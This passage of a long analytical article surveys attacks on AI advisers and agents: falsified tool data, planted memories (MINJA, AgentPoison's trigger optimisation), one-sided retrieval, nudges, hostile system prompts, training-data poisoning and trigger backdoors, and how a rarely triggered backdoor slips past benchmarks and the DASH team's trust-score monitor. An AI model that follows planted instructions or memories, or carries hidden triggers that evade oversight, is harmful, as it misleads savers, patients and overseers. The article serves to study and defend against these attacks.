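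Across the eight models, 65% to 99% of turns in the altered sessions included at least one stock that was too risky for the investor. This range overstates the attack's effect, because 46% to 78% of turns in the seven-model version did so even with correct data. A single risky stock makes a turn a violation, and only four of the ten stocks fall within a low risk limit. Some investors also chose stocks far riskier than their stated tolerance. If a cautious investor announces a purchase of Tesla and the agent then includes Tesla in its list, the turn counts as a violation.

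The first turn is a fairer comparison because the investors haven't chosen anything yet. In Wu and colleagues' published first-turn lists for Claude, one of the ten investors received a stock above the limit with correct data, and all ten did with altered data. The average true risk of the recommended stocks rose by 1.73 points. So the attack was very effective, although the rates over whole conversations measure its effect poorly.

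| What the researchers altered | Turns with a stock above the investor's limit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.3% |
| Headlines only | 78.7% |
| Memory only (taken from the attacked session) | 83.0% |
| Volatility, losses and returns only | 83.9% |
| Risk scores only, inverted | 84.3% |
| Everything | 92.6% |
| All current data, with a clean memory | 94.8% |

*Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10 investors, 23 turns each.*

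The last row is the source of the finding in *Sell Me This Stock* that 95% of the violations remain when only the current turn's data are false. With Claude as the model, the agent did no better with a clean memory than under the full attack. False memory alone raised the violation rate by about five points, but it added nothing once the current data were false. An operator who inspects only the agent's memory would therefore miss the false data that cause most of the violations.

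The headlines barely changed the violation rate. Wu and colleagues report that headlines alone still caused significant drift, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much two lists differ in content and order. But that drift was 0.176, and two runs of the same conversation with correct data already differ by 0.174 to 0.230 on the models the team accessed over the internet, including Claude, so most or all of it could be chance. The false numbers caused the harm, and even small changes to them were enough. When the researchers moved risk scores by no more than one point, 93.9% of turns still broke the limit. A one-point change can bring a stock with a true score of 3 within a limit of 2.

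The experiment covers only the recommendation. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) generated the conversations in *Conv-FinRe* from ten people's questionnaire answers and their logged choices in an investing simulation. The investors' messages are therefore fixed, so nobody in the altered sessions could object to the advice or act on it.

### How a ranking score misses unsuitable advice

Operators often monitor a recommender with a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. It rewards a list for putting valuable items near the top. Each item has a relevance grade, and the item in position k contributes its grade divided by a discount that grows with k:

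DCG = Σ rel(k) / log₂(k + 1)

NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible list)

A perfect list scores 1. The score reflects an investor's risk tolerance only if the grades take it into account. In this experiment, each stock had the same grade for every investor. The grades came from a Conv-FinRe ranking based on a stock's average return over the past week, minus penalties for volatility and losses, so a speculative stock can earn a high grade after a good week.

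Suppose a saver with a risk limit of 2 is choosing from four funds. Funds A and B are safe, with risk scores of 1 and 2, and have grades of 3 and 2. Funds C and D are risky, with risk scores of 4 and 5, and have the same grades of 3 and 2. A list with A first and B second has a DCG of 3/1 + 2/1.585 = 4.26, and so does a list with C first and D second. The best possible pair, A and C, has a DCG of 4.89, so both lists have an NDCG of 0.87.

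Wu and colleagues propose a suitability-aware version, sNDCG. It gives a grade of zero to any item above the user's limit and compares the list with the best possible list that contains only suitable items.

| Recommended list | NDCG | sNDCG |
|---|---|---|
| A, B (both safe) | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| C, D (both risky) | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| C, A (risky fund first) | 1.00 | 0.44 |

*Illustrative figures for a saver with a risk limit of 2.*

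The third list is the most worrying for an operator, since the ordinary score is perfect although the top recommendation is unsuitable.

In the experiment, Claude's average NDCG hardly changed when the data were false (0.744 before, 0.723 after), but its sNDCG fell from 0.467 to 0.290. The researchers summarise such changes by dividing the altered session's score by the clean session's on each turn and averaging the ratios. Across the seven models, this average was 0.99 to 1.25 for NDCG and 0.51 to 0.74 for sNDCG.

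The second range probably overstates the loss. The calculation leaves out turns where the clean list scored zero, and on those turns the altered list could only match or beat it. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the ratio was 0.71, although its average sNDCG fell only from 0.278 to 0.272. Most of the other models' averages fell by a fifth or more, so the basic finding holds, but more strongly for some models than for others.

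An operator needs correct risk scores to calculate sNDCG. If the scores come from the same corrupted feed the agent uses, fund C will again look safe. The risk limit is also only a rough measure of suitability. *One Size Fits None* (2026) points out that financial rules require an adviser to consider a client's capacity to bear losses as well as their willingness to take risks. A saver who is willing to take risks but needs the money next year could get a list that has a perfect sNDCG but is still wrong for her.

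### Why warnings and self-checks did not repair the advice

The agents rarely questioned the data. When they cited a risk score in the altered sessions, they repeated the false value 80% of the time. In the seven-model version, the rate ranged from 11% for Ministral 3 14B to 100% for two Qwen models, with Claude and GPT-5.2 at 85%.

Claude's training knowledge sometimes showed in its responses. In 79% of the turns where it cited Tesla's false score of 1, it described 1 as the highest risk on the scale, which fit what it had learned about Tesla in training. By contrast, it called Amazon safe or suitable in 86% of its citations of that stock's score. In about 2% of turns it noticed that something was wrong, but its recommendations stayed the same.

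*Sell Me This Stock* attributes the problem to frontier models' faithful use of tool output, the same quality that makes them good agents. This is plausible, but the comparison between models only weakly supports it. Claude broke the limit more often than Qwen2.5-7B under attack (92.6% of turns against 64.8%), but Claude's rate with correct data was already the highest of the seven models. The two models differed more clearly in how often they described risky stocks in reassuring language (69% of turns for Claude against 14% for Qwen2.5-7B), so a user of the stronger model would see the wrong stock presented more reassuringly.

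The researchers tried three repairs. The simplest was to tell the agent to verify its own answer. This failed because the agent checked the answer against the same false data, which showed Amazon with a score of 2, within the limit of 2.

A second repair directly altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B, but it recovered less than 6% of the lost safety. Wu and colleagues had first examined the model with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that researchers can compare. Inverted risk scores changed that activity differently from randomly shuffled ones. The researchers took this as evidence that the model distinguishes the manipulation internally, but only the inverted scores form a consistent pattern, so the activity might differ even if nothing in the model represents tampering.

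The most surprising failure was a cross-check in which a model compared the tool's data with its training knowledge. On a frontier model, the check flagged the false data in 99% to 100% of turns, yet the overall suitability of the advice did not improve. Evidently, a model that almost never objects unprompted can recognise false data when asked to check and still use them to build its list. The flag marks Tesla's score as wrong but does not supply a correct one. An operator could use ordinary software to block the recommendation whenever the flag appears, provided that the check does not flag correct data. The researchers conclude that a safe system needs a suitability check against a source the agent cannot influence.

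### False preferences and facts in memory

False market data stop affecting new advice once the feed is corrected, except through anything the agent has saved. A memory entry can affect advice for as long as it is stored. In later conversations, the software gives the model any relevant notes from memory, and the model treats them as background about the user. A planted note that the saver trusts a certain fund company has no obvious sign of being false, because many genuine notes look the same.

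Microsoft illustrates the delay with a fictional finance chief who clicks a summary button on a blog post. Weeks later, having forgotten the click, the same person asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers, and it strongly recommends the one the button planted in its memory. Some of the real attempts Microsoft found went beyond naming a trusted source and stored a whole sales pitch. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools whose makers advertise them as a way to gain a presence in AI memory. It also warns that an assistant whose memory lists a site as trusted may also rely on comments that strangers leave there. In several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own assistant, so some of these links may already have stopped working.

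An AI assistant can store a false fact in memory without the user clicking anything. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption, where hidden text names a firm as the official emergency booking service, and saves this as a useful fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the firm. The original page is not part of this second conversation, so a filter that checks only what the agent is reading at that moment would find nothing. Forcepoint suggests storing each memory with its origin and asking the user to confirm any new entry that contradicts an old one.

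The scenario is not an experiment, but researchers have tested MINJA, an attack that plants false records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries. TechRadar reports that the attack got the records into memory more than 95% of the time and produced the wrong output more than 70% of the time on three models. According to a later study of agents that handle health records, MINJA's developers tested it under idealised conditions.

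AgentPoison, an attack by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), is an early example that shows how an adversary can control the moment of recall. Many agents store past requests together with their solutions. For a new request, the agent converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and retrieves the stored requests nearest to it. The adversary adds a few records with harmful solutions and puts a chosen trigger phrase in each stored request. The aim is for any request that contains the trigger to land near those records and far from everything else. To find such a trigger x, the researchers minimise

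L_uni(x) + λ L_cpt(x)

The first term falls as requests with the trigger move away from ordinary ones, the second falls as requests with the trigger cluster together, and λ balances the two terms. Two other constraints keep the trigger phrase readable and make the harmful output likely once the agent has retrieved the records.

The researchers tested AgentPoison on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent. Poisoned records made up less than 0.1% of the store, but the agents retrieved them for 82% of requests with the trigger, and the attack achieved its final aim 63% of the time. Performance on other requests fell by less than 1%, so routine testing would probably not reveal the attack. The attack needs the trigger to appear in the victim's request, and a saver is unlikely to type an odd phrase by accident. A planted preference for a fund company needs no trigger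 phrase, because any question about funds can bring it up.

Stored preferences can also influence an agent's tool calls in tasks where they don't apply. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* found this when it tested seven frontier models on 105 scenarios in which the agent's memory contained a trait such as impatience or concern about cost. An adversary might therefore plant an innocent-looking trait instead of a brand name, although the benchmark didn't include such an attack.

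Risk tolerance is the obvious client trait for an attacker to falsify in an AI financial adviser's memory. *One Size Fits None* found that language models base their investment advice mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance and largely ignore the client's other circumstances. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites a finding by Rumpf and colleagues that a model's advice responds about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice does. Changing one word in memory from "low" to "high" could therefore outweigh most of what a client has said about her debts and retirement date.

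Sometimes an agent itself changes what its memory says about a user. In one of Wu and colleagues' altered sessions, Claude first recommended risky stocks to a cautious investor because the stocks' scores were false, and the software saved those picks in memory. On the third turn, Claude took its own earlier picks as evidence that the investor accepted more risk and raised the stored risk tolerance from low to moderate. By the twelfth turn, it had raised the tolerance to high. In the session with correct data, the tolerance also rose to moderate on the third turn because this investor really had become bolder, so the attack accounts for only part of the change.

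### One-sided evidence without false statements

An adversary can also choose which true or reasonable documents the agent sees, without tampering with its data or memory. A fund company with influence over a search ranking could fill the results with accurate articles about its good years. Checking the articles for false claims or injected instructions would not reveal the manipulation.

Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, measured how far such a selection can shift a decision, using 100 computer-generated posts about remote work that ranged from strongly pro-office to strongly pro-remote. Models made six company decisions, such as where staff should work and whom to hire, each with an office option (scored 0), a hybrid option (1) and a remote option (2).

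In one comparison, Llama 3.2-3B read 50 posts before choosing a work policy. When the posts were balanced or favoured remote work, it chose the remote option in all 50 trials. When they favoured office work, it chose hybrid in 34 of 50. Reordering a fixed set of posts had no significant effect. Gemma 4-e4b chose hybrid every time, whatever it read.

Replaying long contexts for every model and decision is expensive, so Usman asked whether a short test could predict the result. The effect of k documents is

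Δ(k) = average of [Y(office set) − Y(remote set)]

where Y is the score of the model's decision and the average runs over pairs of mirrored document sets. A value of −1 means that the office documents moved the decision one full step towards the office, compared with the remote documents. The audit measures Δ(5) and uses it, unchanged, as the forecast for Δ(45). The two sets have no documents in common.

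Usman fixed the method before applying it to three held-back models, which gave 18 combinations of model and decision. The rank correlation between the short and long results was 0.855, where 1 would mean that both put the combinations in the same order. The forecasts were off by 0.167 on average, compared with 0.436 for a forecast of no effect. With a threshold of 0.2, the audit flagged nine of the 13 combinations with a sizeable effect and raised no false alarms. A flag is therefore a good reason to examine the system more closely, but because the audit missed four combinations, a clean result doesn't establish that the system is safe.

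Warning the models that an untrusted ranker might have favoured one viewpoint did not reliably reduce the effect. Three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, all based on GPT-5.6, were more resistant. They reacted measurably to five documents, but none of their responses to 45 documents was significant after correction for multiple tests. With only 20 pairs of runs for each, small effects could have been missed.

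The audit measures influence but not whether that influence is bad. An agent that reads 40 sensible arguments for the office and none against it should lean towards the office. If it makes a mistake, the mistake is assuming that the selection is representative. The question of remote work also has no agreed right answer, so the experiment provides no estimate of lost decision accuracy. A task with a right answer, such as choosing the cheapest of five funds, would allow an estimate, but a single document with the correct fees might outweigh any number of one-sided articles.

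### Defaults, labels and other nudges

The way a page presents a choice can influence the agent even when the evidence is complete. A nudge is a change in presentation, such as marking one option as the default, that leaves every option available. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared eight models with people in a game where players choose a basket of prizes. The baskets' contents start out hidden, and players spend points to reveal them. In some rounds the game offers one basket as a default, which the player can accept or decline.

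People earned about 161 points without the default and 175 with it. GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku all averaged exactly 179.54 with the default. Without it, GPT-4o Mini averaged 143 and the other three averaged between 148 and 163. The simplest explanation for the identical averages is that all four models accepted the default every time.

Following the default worked well in this game because the default was the basket with the most prizes. The models that followed it did better than the people who sometimes resisted it, and perfect play would have earned about 184 points. Following the default becomes dangerous when a seller chooses it. Cherep and colleagues found that asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, did not remove their sensitivity to the nudge. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

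Newer models still respond to some cues. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) had models choose between academic papers and added a prestigious affiliation to some of the entries. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by up to 32.5 percentage points, while changing an entry's position or length altered it by only one point. The researchers invented the affiliations for the test, but a real one might work just as well, and a fund company that employs a famous economist can mention that on every page without writing anything false.

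## Altered instructions, poisoned training and failure of the whole system

An agent that reads accurate pages and correct data can still give bad advice if someone has changed the instructions, ranking rules or trained model that it uses to turn inputs into a recommendation. The operator's standing instructions are the simplest target, because an adversary needs only the right to edit one text. To poison the training, an adversary needs a way to get material into the data that a developer collects. Changing the finished model requires control of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Any of these changes can affect everyone who uses the agent, whereas a planted page affects only the questions that lead an agent to it.

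### Changed standing instructions

Developers train language models to follow an operator's instructions, so a model will often follow a hostile operator's instructions too. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Modi, Menz and colleagues instructed five models to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone, then asked each model ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times.

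The University of South Australia (2025) adds that the chatbots invented references from reputable sources, and that only developers can give instructions of this kind. That restriction offers little protection, because the team found it could produce similar disinformation through OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers customised versions of ChatGPT to the public.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of attacks on chatbots' recommendations rather than on their factual claims. They gave eight models summaries of 200 hospital patients' notes and added a hostile instruction that the chatbot's users would not see. The instruction cut the share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended the Covid-19 vaccine from 88% to 6%. Its recommendations of a dangerous drug combination rose from 1% to 61%, and of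 MRI scans from 30% to 94%. The models also wrote plausible medical reasons for the bad advice.

The instruction specified what to recommend, so the experiment mainly measures how well models follow instructions. PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model, was the most resistant to it in recommendations about drugs and scans, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the model's generally poor understanding of instructions.

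A doctor using one of these chatbots would have had trouble noticing the attack. Without any hostile instruction, the models recommended the vaccine for between 8% (Llama-2 70B) and 100% (GPT-4) of patients, so advice against it could come from an adversary or from the model's normal behavior.

Newer chatbots have uneven protection against requests for false health claims. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 test in which six consumer chatbots each received 90 such requests. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation, while Grok, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI each produced it for 54 to 66 of the requests. Gemini refused all 30 direct requests but complied with 58 of the 60 that asked it to play a character or write fiction.

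Unlike in the 2025 experiment, the requests here came from the user, and the companies' own instructions and filters were in place. Those instructions and filters may matter a great deal, since Copilot, running on GPT-5, complied with 60 requests, while ChatGPT, running on the closely related GPT-5.1, complied with none. A hostile operator who builds a chatbot on the bare model writes its instructions and may be able to leave out the filters.

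### The change to Grok's prompt

For several hours in May 2025, an altered instruction caused Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. A user who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got a passage about these claims, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

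404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". xAI promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that an insider was responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the people involved.

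The edit changed what Grok talked about, but there is no evidence that it changed any recommendation. It was easy to detect because Grok posted its off-topic replies in public. An instruction that applied only to questions about funds would have produced answers on the expected subject, so users might not have noticed it for months.

One safeguard is to publish an agent's instructions so that outsiders can inspect them, as xAI does. Its limits became clear in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update to its own code, so there was apparently no adversary this time. Willison noticed that an instruction xAI held partly responsible was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. Outsiders could miss an altered instruction unless the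 published text always matches the one in use.

### Poisoned training data

An outsider with no access to an operator's instructions may be able to influence the model through its training text. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, describes a simulated attack that its researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They added medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful output, and standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. The researchers also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but that figure does not measure how often it would also reject sound advice.

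Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. If an adversary needed to poison a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to attack because they are usually trained on more text. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch and tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

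The backdoor made the models write gibberish, which would be useless for promoting a fund. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues used a trigger to switch a model from English to German, or to make it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. None of these behaviours is a recommendation, but an earlier attack they cite comes closer. Wan and colleagues (2023) used about 100 poisoned examples to give chosen phrases a negative connotation, which a company could do to a competitor's name.

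A backdoor planted so early may also not last until the model is released. Developers train a model further to turn it into an assistant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive a realistic version of this training. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can also have the opposite effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy on 5,000 of these exchanges. The lists contained no German, but a model can pass on a trait to a copy that starts from the same weights, even through unrelated text.

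After training on the poisoned lists alone, the copy never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which a model without the German instruction had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. More training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

The researchers' explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so training can attribute the German to either. It attributes it to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and ordinary conversation doesn't include that task. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only thing that predicts German. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

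L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1) raises L to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. These values are close to the measured results, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match only weakly supports the explanation.

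A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong with it. Clarke and colleagues found a similar pattern with examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the criterion for grading its work. The examples came with an instruction asking for reward hacking. When general questions came with the same instruction, 4.3% of the model's answers were misaligned (broadly harmful or hostile) before training, 6.7% after training on the examples alone, and 15.7% after training on a mix of the examples and clean ones.

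These results are consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data made little difference. When they fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples), each harmful request with the trigger had a clean counterpart without it, so the model always had the contrast it needed. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small models, and large ones may behave differently.

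None of their experiments measured which option a model recommends. The experiment closest to the saver's case trained a model on risky financial advice. Training on this advice alone made the model misaligned on every prompt, which testers would soon notice. When the training data also included a trigger and general instruction data, the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present.

### How a changed model passes its tests

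An adversary can offer developers a doctored model instead of relying on them to collect poisoned text. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* described how to insert false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The researchers tested this with 1,025 false facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

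Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own poisoned answers. They compared each one with a model fine-tuned on clean answers about the same patients, and gave both versions standard medical exams.

| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | Clean answers | Poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommends the dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |
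| MedQA exam, vaccine version | 81.9% | 78.9% |
| MedQA exam, drug version | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| MedQA exam, scans and tests version | 80.2% | 81.5% |

*The first three rows are shares of patients, and the last three are exam scores.*

The researchers slightly overstate the similarity of the exam scores when they call them equivalent. On another exam, PubMedQA, the poisoned drug version scored 61.2% and its clean counterpart 67.7%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. But a hospital that downloads a model has no clean counterpart to compare it with, and a score of 61.2% would not look suspicious, because another clean version scored 61.6%.

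The bad advice became more common as the share of poisoned examples grew, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. In a training set of 1,000 patients, that is 750 examples, which is closer to 250 documents than the percentage suggests. The share also matters more here because the attack used no trigger, so clean and poisoned examples containing opposite advice about similar patients directly counteracted each other.

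The lack of a trigger makes these models easy to catch, since a hospital could simply test their advice on vaccines. A backdoored model is much harder to catch. Suppose a model gives savers correct advice 90% of the time, except that it always recommends the adversary's fund, wrongly, when a trigger appears. If one question in 10,000 contains the trigger, the model's overall accuracy is

0.9999 × 90% + 0.0001 × 0% = 89.991%

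A test of 1,000 typical questions has a 90% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the model does as well as a clean one. One triggered question would lower the score by at most 0.1 points, and scores on a test of this size typically vary by about one point through chance. A tester would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, and would then have to pick out that one error from about 3,000 ordinary ones. But over a million real questions, the trigger would cause the model to recommend the adversary's fund to about 100 savers.

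A trigger that rarely appears in general tests can be common among the people the adversary wants to reach. If the trigger is the name of a competing fund, for example, every saver who asks about that fund gets the wrong advice.

### From a bad recommendation to a system failure

A system failure occurs when a system leaves its task unfinished or breaks a safety limit. A bad recommendation does not always lead to one, because the saver may reject the advice. A system can also fail after a good recommendation, for instance if the program that places the order crashes before the market closes. But when no person reviews a recommendation before it is carried out, a bad one can quickly lead to a system failure.

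Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, studied this danger in language models that control simulated cars and household robots. These models read a description of their surroundings and choose the next action. In the experiments, the adversary fine-tunes a model to contain a backdoor and publishes it, and customers adopt it because it drives well. The harmful actions included accelerating towards an obstacle and putting a knife on a bed.

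The attack on GPT-3.5 succeeded every time when the trigger was a rare word. Without the trigger, the backdoored model made the right decision in 99.2% of highway scenarios, compared with 100% for a model fine-tuned without a backdoor. On a collection of street scenes, it scored 74%, against 72% for the clean model. These differences are small enough that a customer comparing the two models on accuracy would have had little reason to avoid the backdoored one.

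The adversary must still break into the car's system to insert the rare word while it is running. Jiao and colleagues therefore tried physical scenes as triggers, such as a grey trash bin that anyone could put in front of the car. These triggers were less reliable. On GPT-3.5, they worked 95% of the time on the highway and 78% in the street scenes, and the model's ordinary highway accuracy fell to 78%. The backdoor also went off in 12% to 13% of scenes that merely resembled the trigger. In the street scenes, that rate had been 96% before the researchers added near-miss examples with safe decisions and a different style of reasoning. As in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean examples that closely resembled the poisoned ones made the behaviour more specific to its trigger.

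A third method hid the trigger word in an accurate record in the agent's store of past experience. The attack worked whenever the agent retrieved the record, but in the street scenes the agent retrieved it only about a third of the time.

Most of these figures count wrong decisions, which are not yet system failures. The researchers also ran some attacks to completion in simulators. In one attack, a robot that had been asked to wash dishes put a knife on the bed.

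The models in these experiments are several generations old. Later research has shown more about how backdoors get into models, but it has mostly studied simpler behaviours. In 2025, Souly and colleagues left backdoors that make agents take harmful actions to future work, and asked whether these would need more poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2026 study that takes a step in that direction. In it, Dubiński and colleagues transferred backdoors, and a tendency to hack in an agent's environment, from one model to another through seemingly unrelated training data.

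### A team with compromised members

A system with several members might avoid failure even after an adversary has taken over some of them. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulates a surveillance team of ground robots, an AI agent that classifies their pictures, and a human analyst who helps when the agent is uncertain. An adversary could feed false data through the robots, plant a backdoor in the agent or manipulate the analyst. The researchers assumed attempts would succeed most often against robots and least often against people.

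In the full DASH system, members share information, and the system gives suspected members bait tasks, which look like normal work but have answers the command centre already knows. If a member fails one, the centre reinstalls the robot's software, retrains the AI agent or replaces the analyst. The researchers compared this system with three simpler designs.

| Team design | Missions completed | AI agent compromised | Analyst compromised |
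|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information, bait tasks and recovery (DASH) | over 80% | about 10% | under 2% |
| Shared information and recovery | about 60% | about 55% | about 30% |
| Recovery only | about 20% | about 80% | about 65% |
| None of these | about 10% | about 95% | about 90% |

*Moderate attack rate (0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1), with members at their most vulnerable.*

DASH completed about eight times as many missions as the unprotected team, although about 65% of its robots were compromised. The paper's abstract gives the same comparison for "high attack rates", but the paper's other figures for the highest attack rate are lower. DASH's success rate is about 70% in the results section and about 60% in the conclusion, while the unprotected team's is below 10% in both. The improvement is large either way. DASH raised operating costs by 20% to 30% according to the conclusion, and by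 about 50% in the setting shown in the table.

Bait tasks added about 20 percentage points to mission success. Sharing information appears to have added even more, about 40 points, but the recovery-only team also lacked the human analyst's help with uncertain pictures, so that help may account for some of the difference.

The paper also defines success in two ways. Its formula counts correct classifications, which measures decision accuracy, but in its description of the simulation, the team must find its targets before time runs out to succeed. Only failing to find them in time is clearly a failure of the whole system.

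DASH's method of deciding whom to suspect is poorly suited to backdoors. The command centre keeps what the researchers call a trust score, which records how often a member agrees with the others and has nothing to do with a user's belief in the agent:

T = (N_C + 10) / (N_total + 10) × e^(−0.001t)

N_total is the number of tasks the member has completed, N_C is the number on which it agreed with the consensus, and the last factor slowly lowers the score over time t. The centre sends a member a bait task when its score T falls below 0.3. Apart from the slow decline, only a member that disagrees on more than 70% of its tasks falls below this threshold, and even one that always disagrees stays above it for its first 23 tasks. An AI agent that makes a deliberate error on one picture in 10,000 would not attract suspicion. If it did receive a bait task, it would probably pass because the bait would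 lack the trigger, and passing resets its score to 1.

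## Why users go on trusting wrong recommendations

An adversary can do more damage by making the agent wrong more often or by raising w, the rate at which users follow its wrong advice. Wrong advice is easier to accept because the agent gives reasons that sound right and because people tend to check the result less closely when they have handed over a task.

### How an explanation holds trust in place

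A saver who knows a lot about funds can check the agent's reasons against what she knows, but one who doesn't has to rely on features that often accompany good advice, such as a citation, a statistic or a calm, expert tone. A language model can include all of these in an argument for any of the five funds, so they are little help in choosing the right one.

An adversary may attack only the explanation. Software that carries the agent's text to the user's screen could rewrite the reasons without changing the recommendation. The new reasons could make a wrong recommendation more convincing or lead the user to reject a correct one.

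Li and Yin (2024) found in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* that changing only the explanation of an AI's prediction can change what people decide. The explanations were lists of scores. In one of four tasks, participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year after seeing the AI's prediction and a score for how far each feature, such as age or weekly working hours, had pushed it up or down. In the other three tasks, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or looked for bias or toxic content in short texts.

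The researchers first recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small neural network, H, to predict them:

y_h = H(x, y_m, e)

The researchers used a model, H, to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's prediction and a list of scores. H predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task. The researchers then kept the case and the AI's prediction fixed and searched for scores that would make H predict the decision they wanted. The scores still had to point, on balance, towards the AI's actual prediction. But the search started from random numbers and had no access to the AI model, so the final scores contained almost no information about how the AI had reached its prediction.

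In the adversarial version, the researchers tried to make people's decisions unfair, for example by leading them to classify men as high earners and women as low earners. New participants saw the same AI predictions with either genuine or manipulated scores. The manipulated scores significantly widened the gap in error rates between the two groups in three of the four tasks, though only on one of two measures in each. In the toxic-text task the effect was marginal. When the researchers used the same method to steer people towards probably correct answers, accuracy rose in three of the four tasks.

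Both groups saw the same predictions, so the scores must have caused the change in decisions. The evidence that people did not notice the manipulation is weaker. Participants rated the manipulated scores about as transparent and useful as the genuine ones, but the survey measured general impressions, and few people know what genuine scores look like. An adversary would need records of how people responded to earlier explanations. The operator of a popular agent would have plenty of these records, and Li and Yin warn that they need protection.

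### A persuasive case for a wrong answer

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied written explanations, the kind an advisory agent normally gives. They asked 205 people to work through 40 multiple-choice exam questions. Each question came with an answer, presented as the AI's choice, and an explanation of two to five sentences. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. For the wrong answers, a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) wrote an explanation that presented the answer as correct.

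The researchers varied the explanations along four dimensions. The reasoning mode was the form of the argument, such as an analogy, a step-by-step derivation or a what-if comparison. The evidence was a citation with statistics, an equation, or a general appeal to patterns the model had learned. The communication style was neutral, flattering or sympathetic, and the presentation was plain prose or text with visual emphasis such as bullet points and tables. Including the plain versions, this gives 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 126 combinations. They also discarded the explanations that looked least trustworthy, as a real adversary would.

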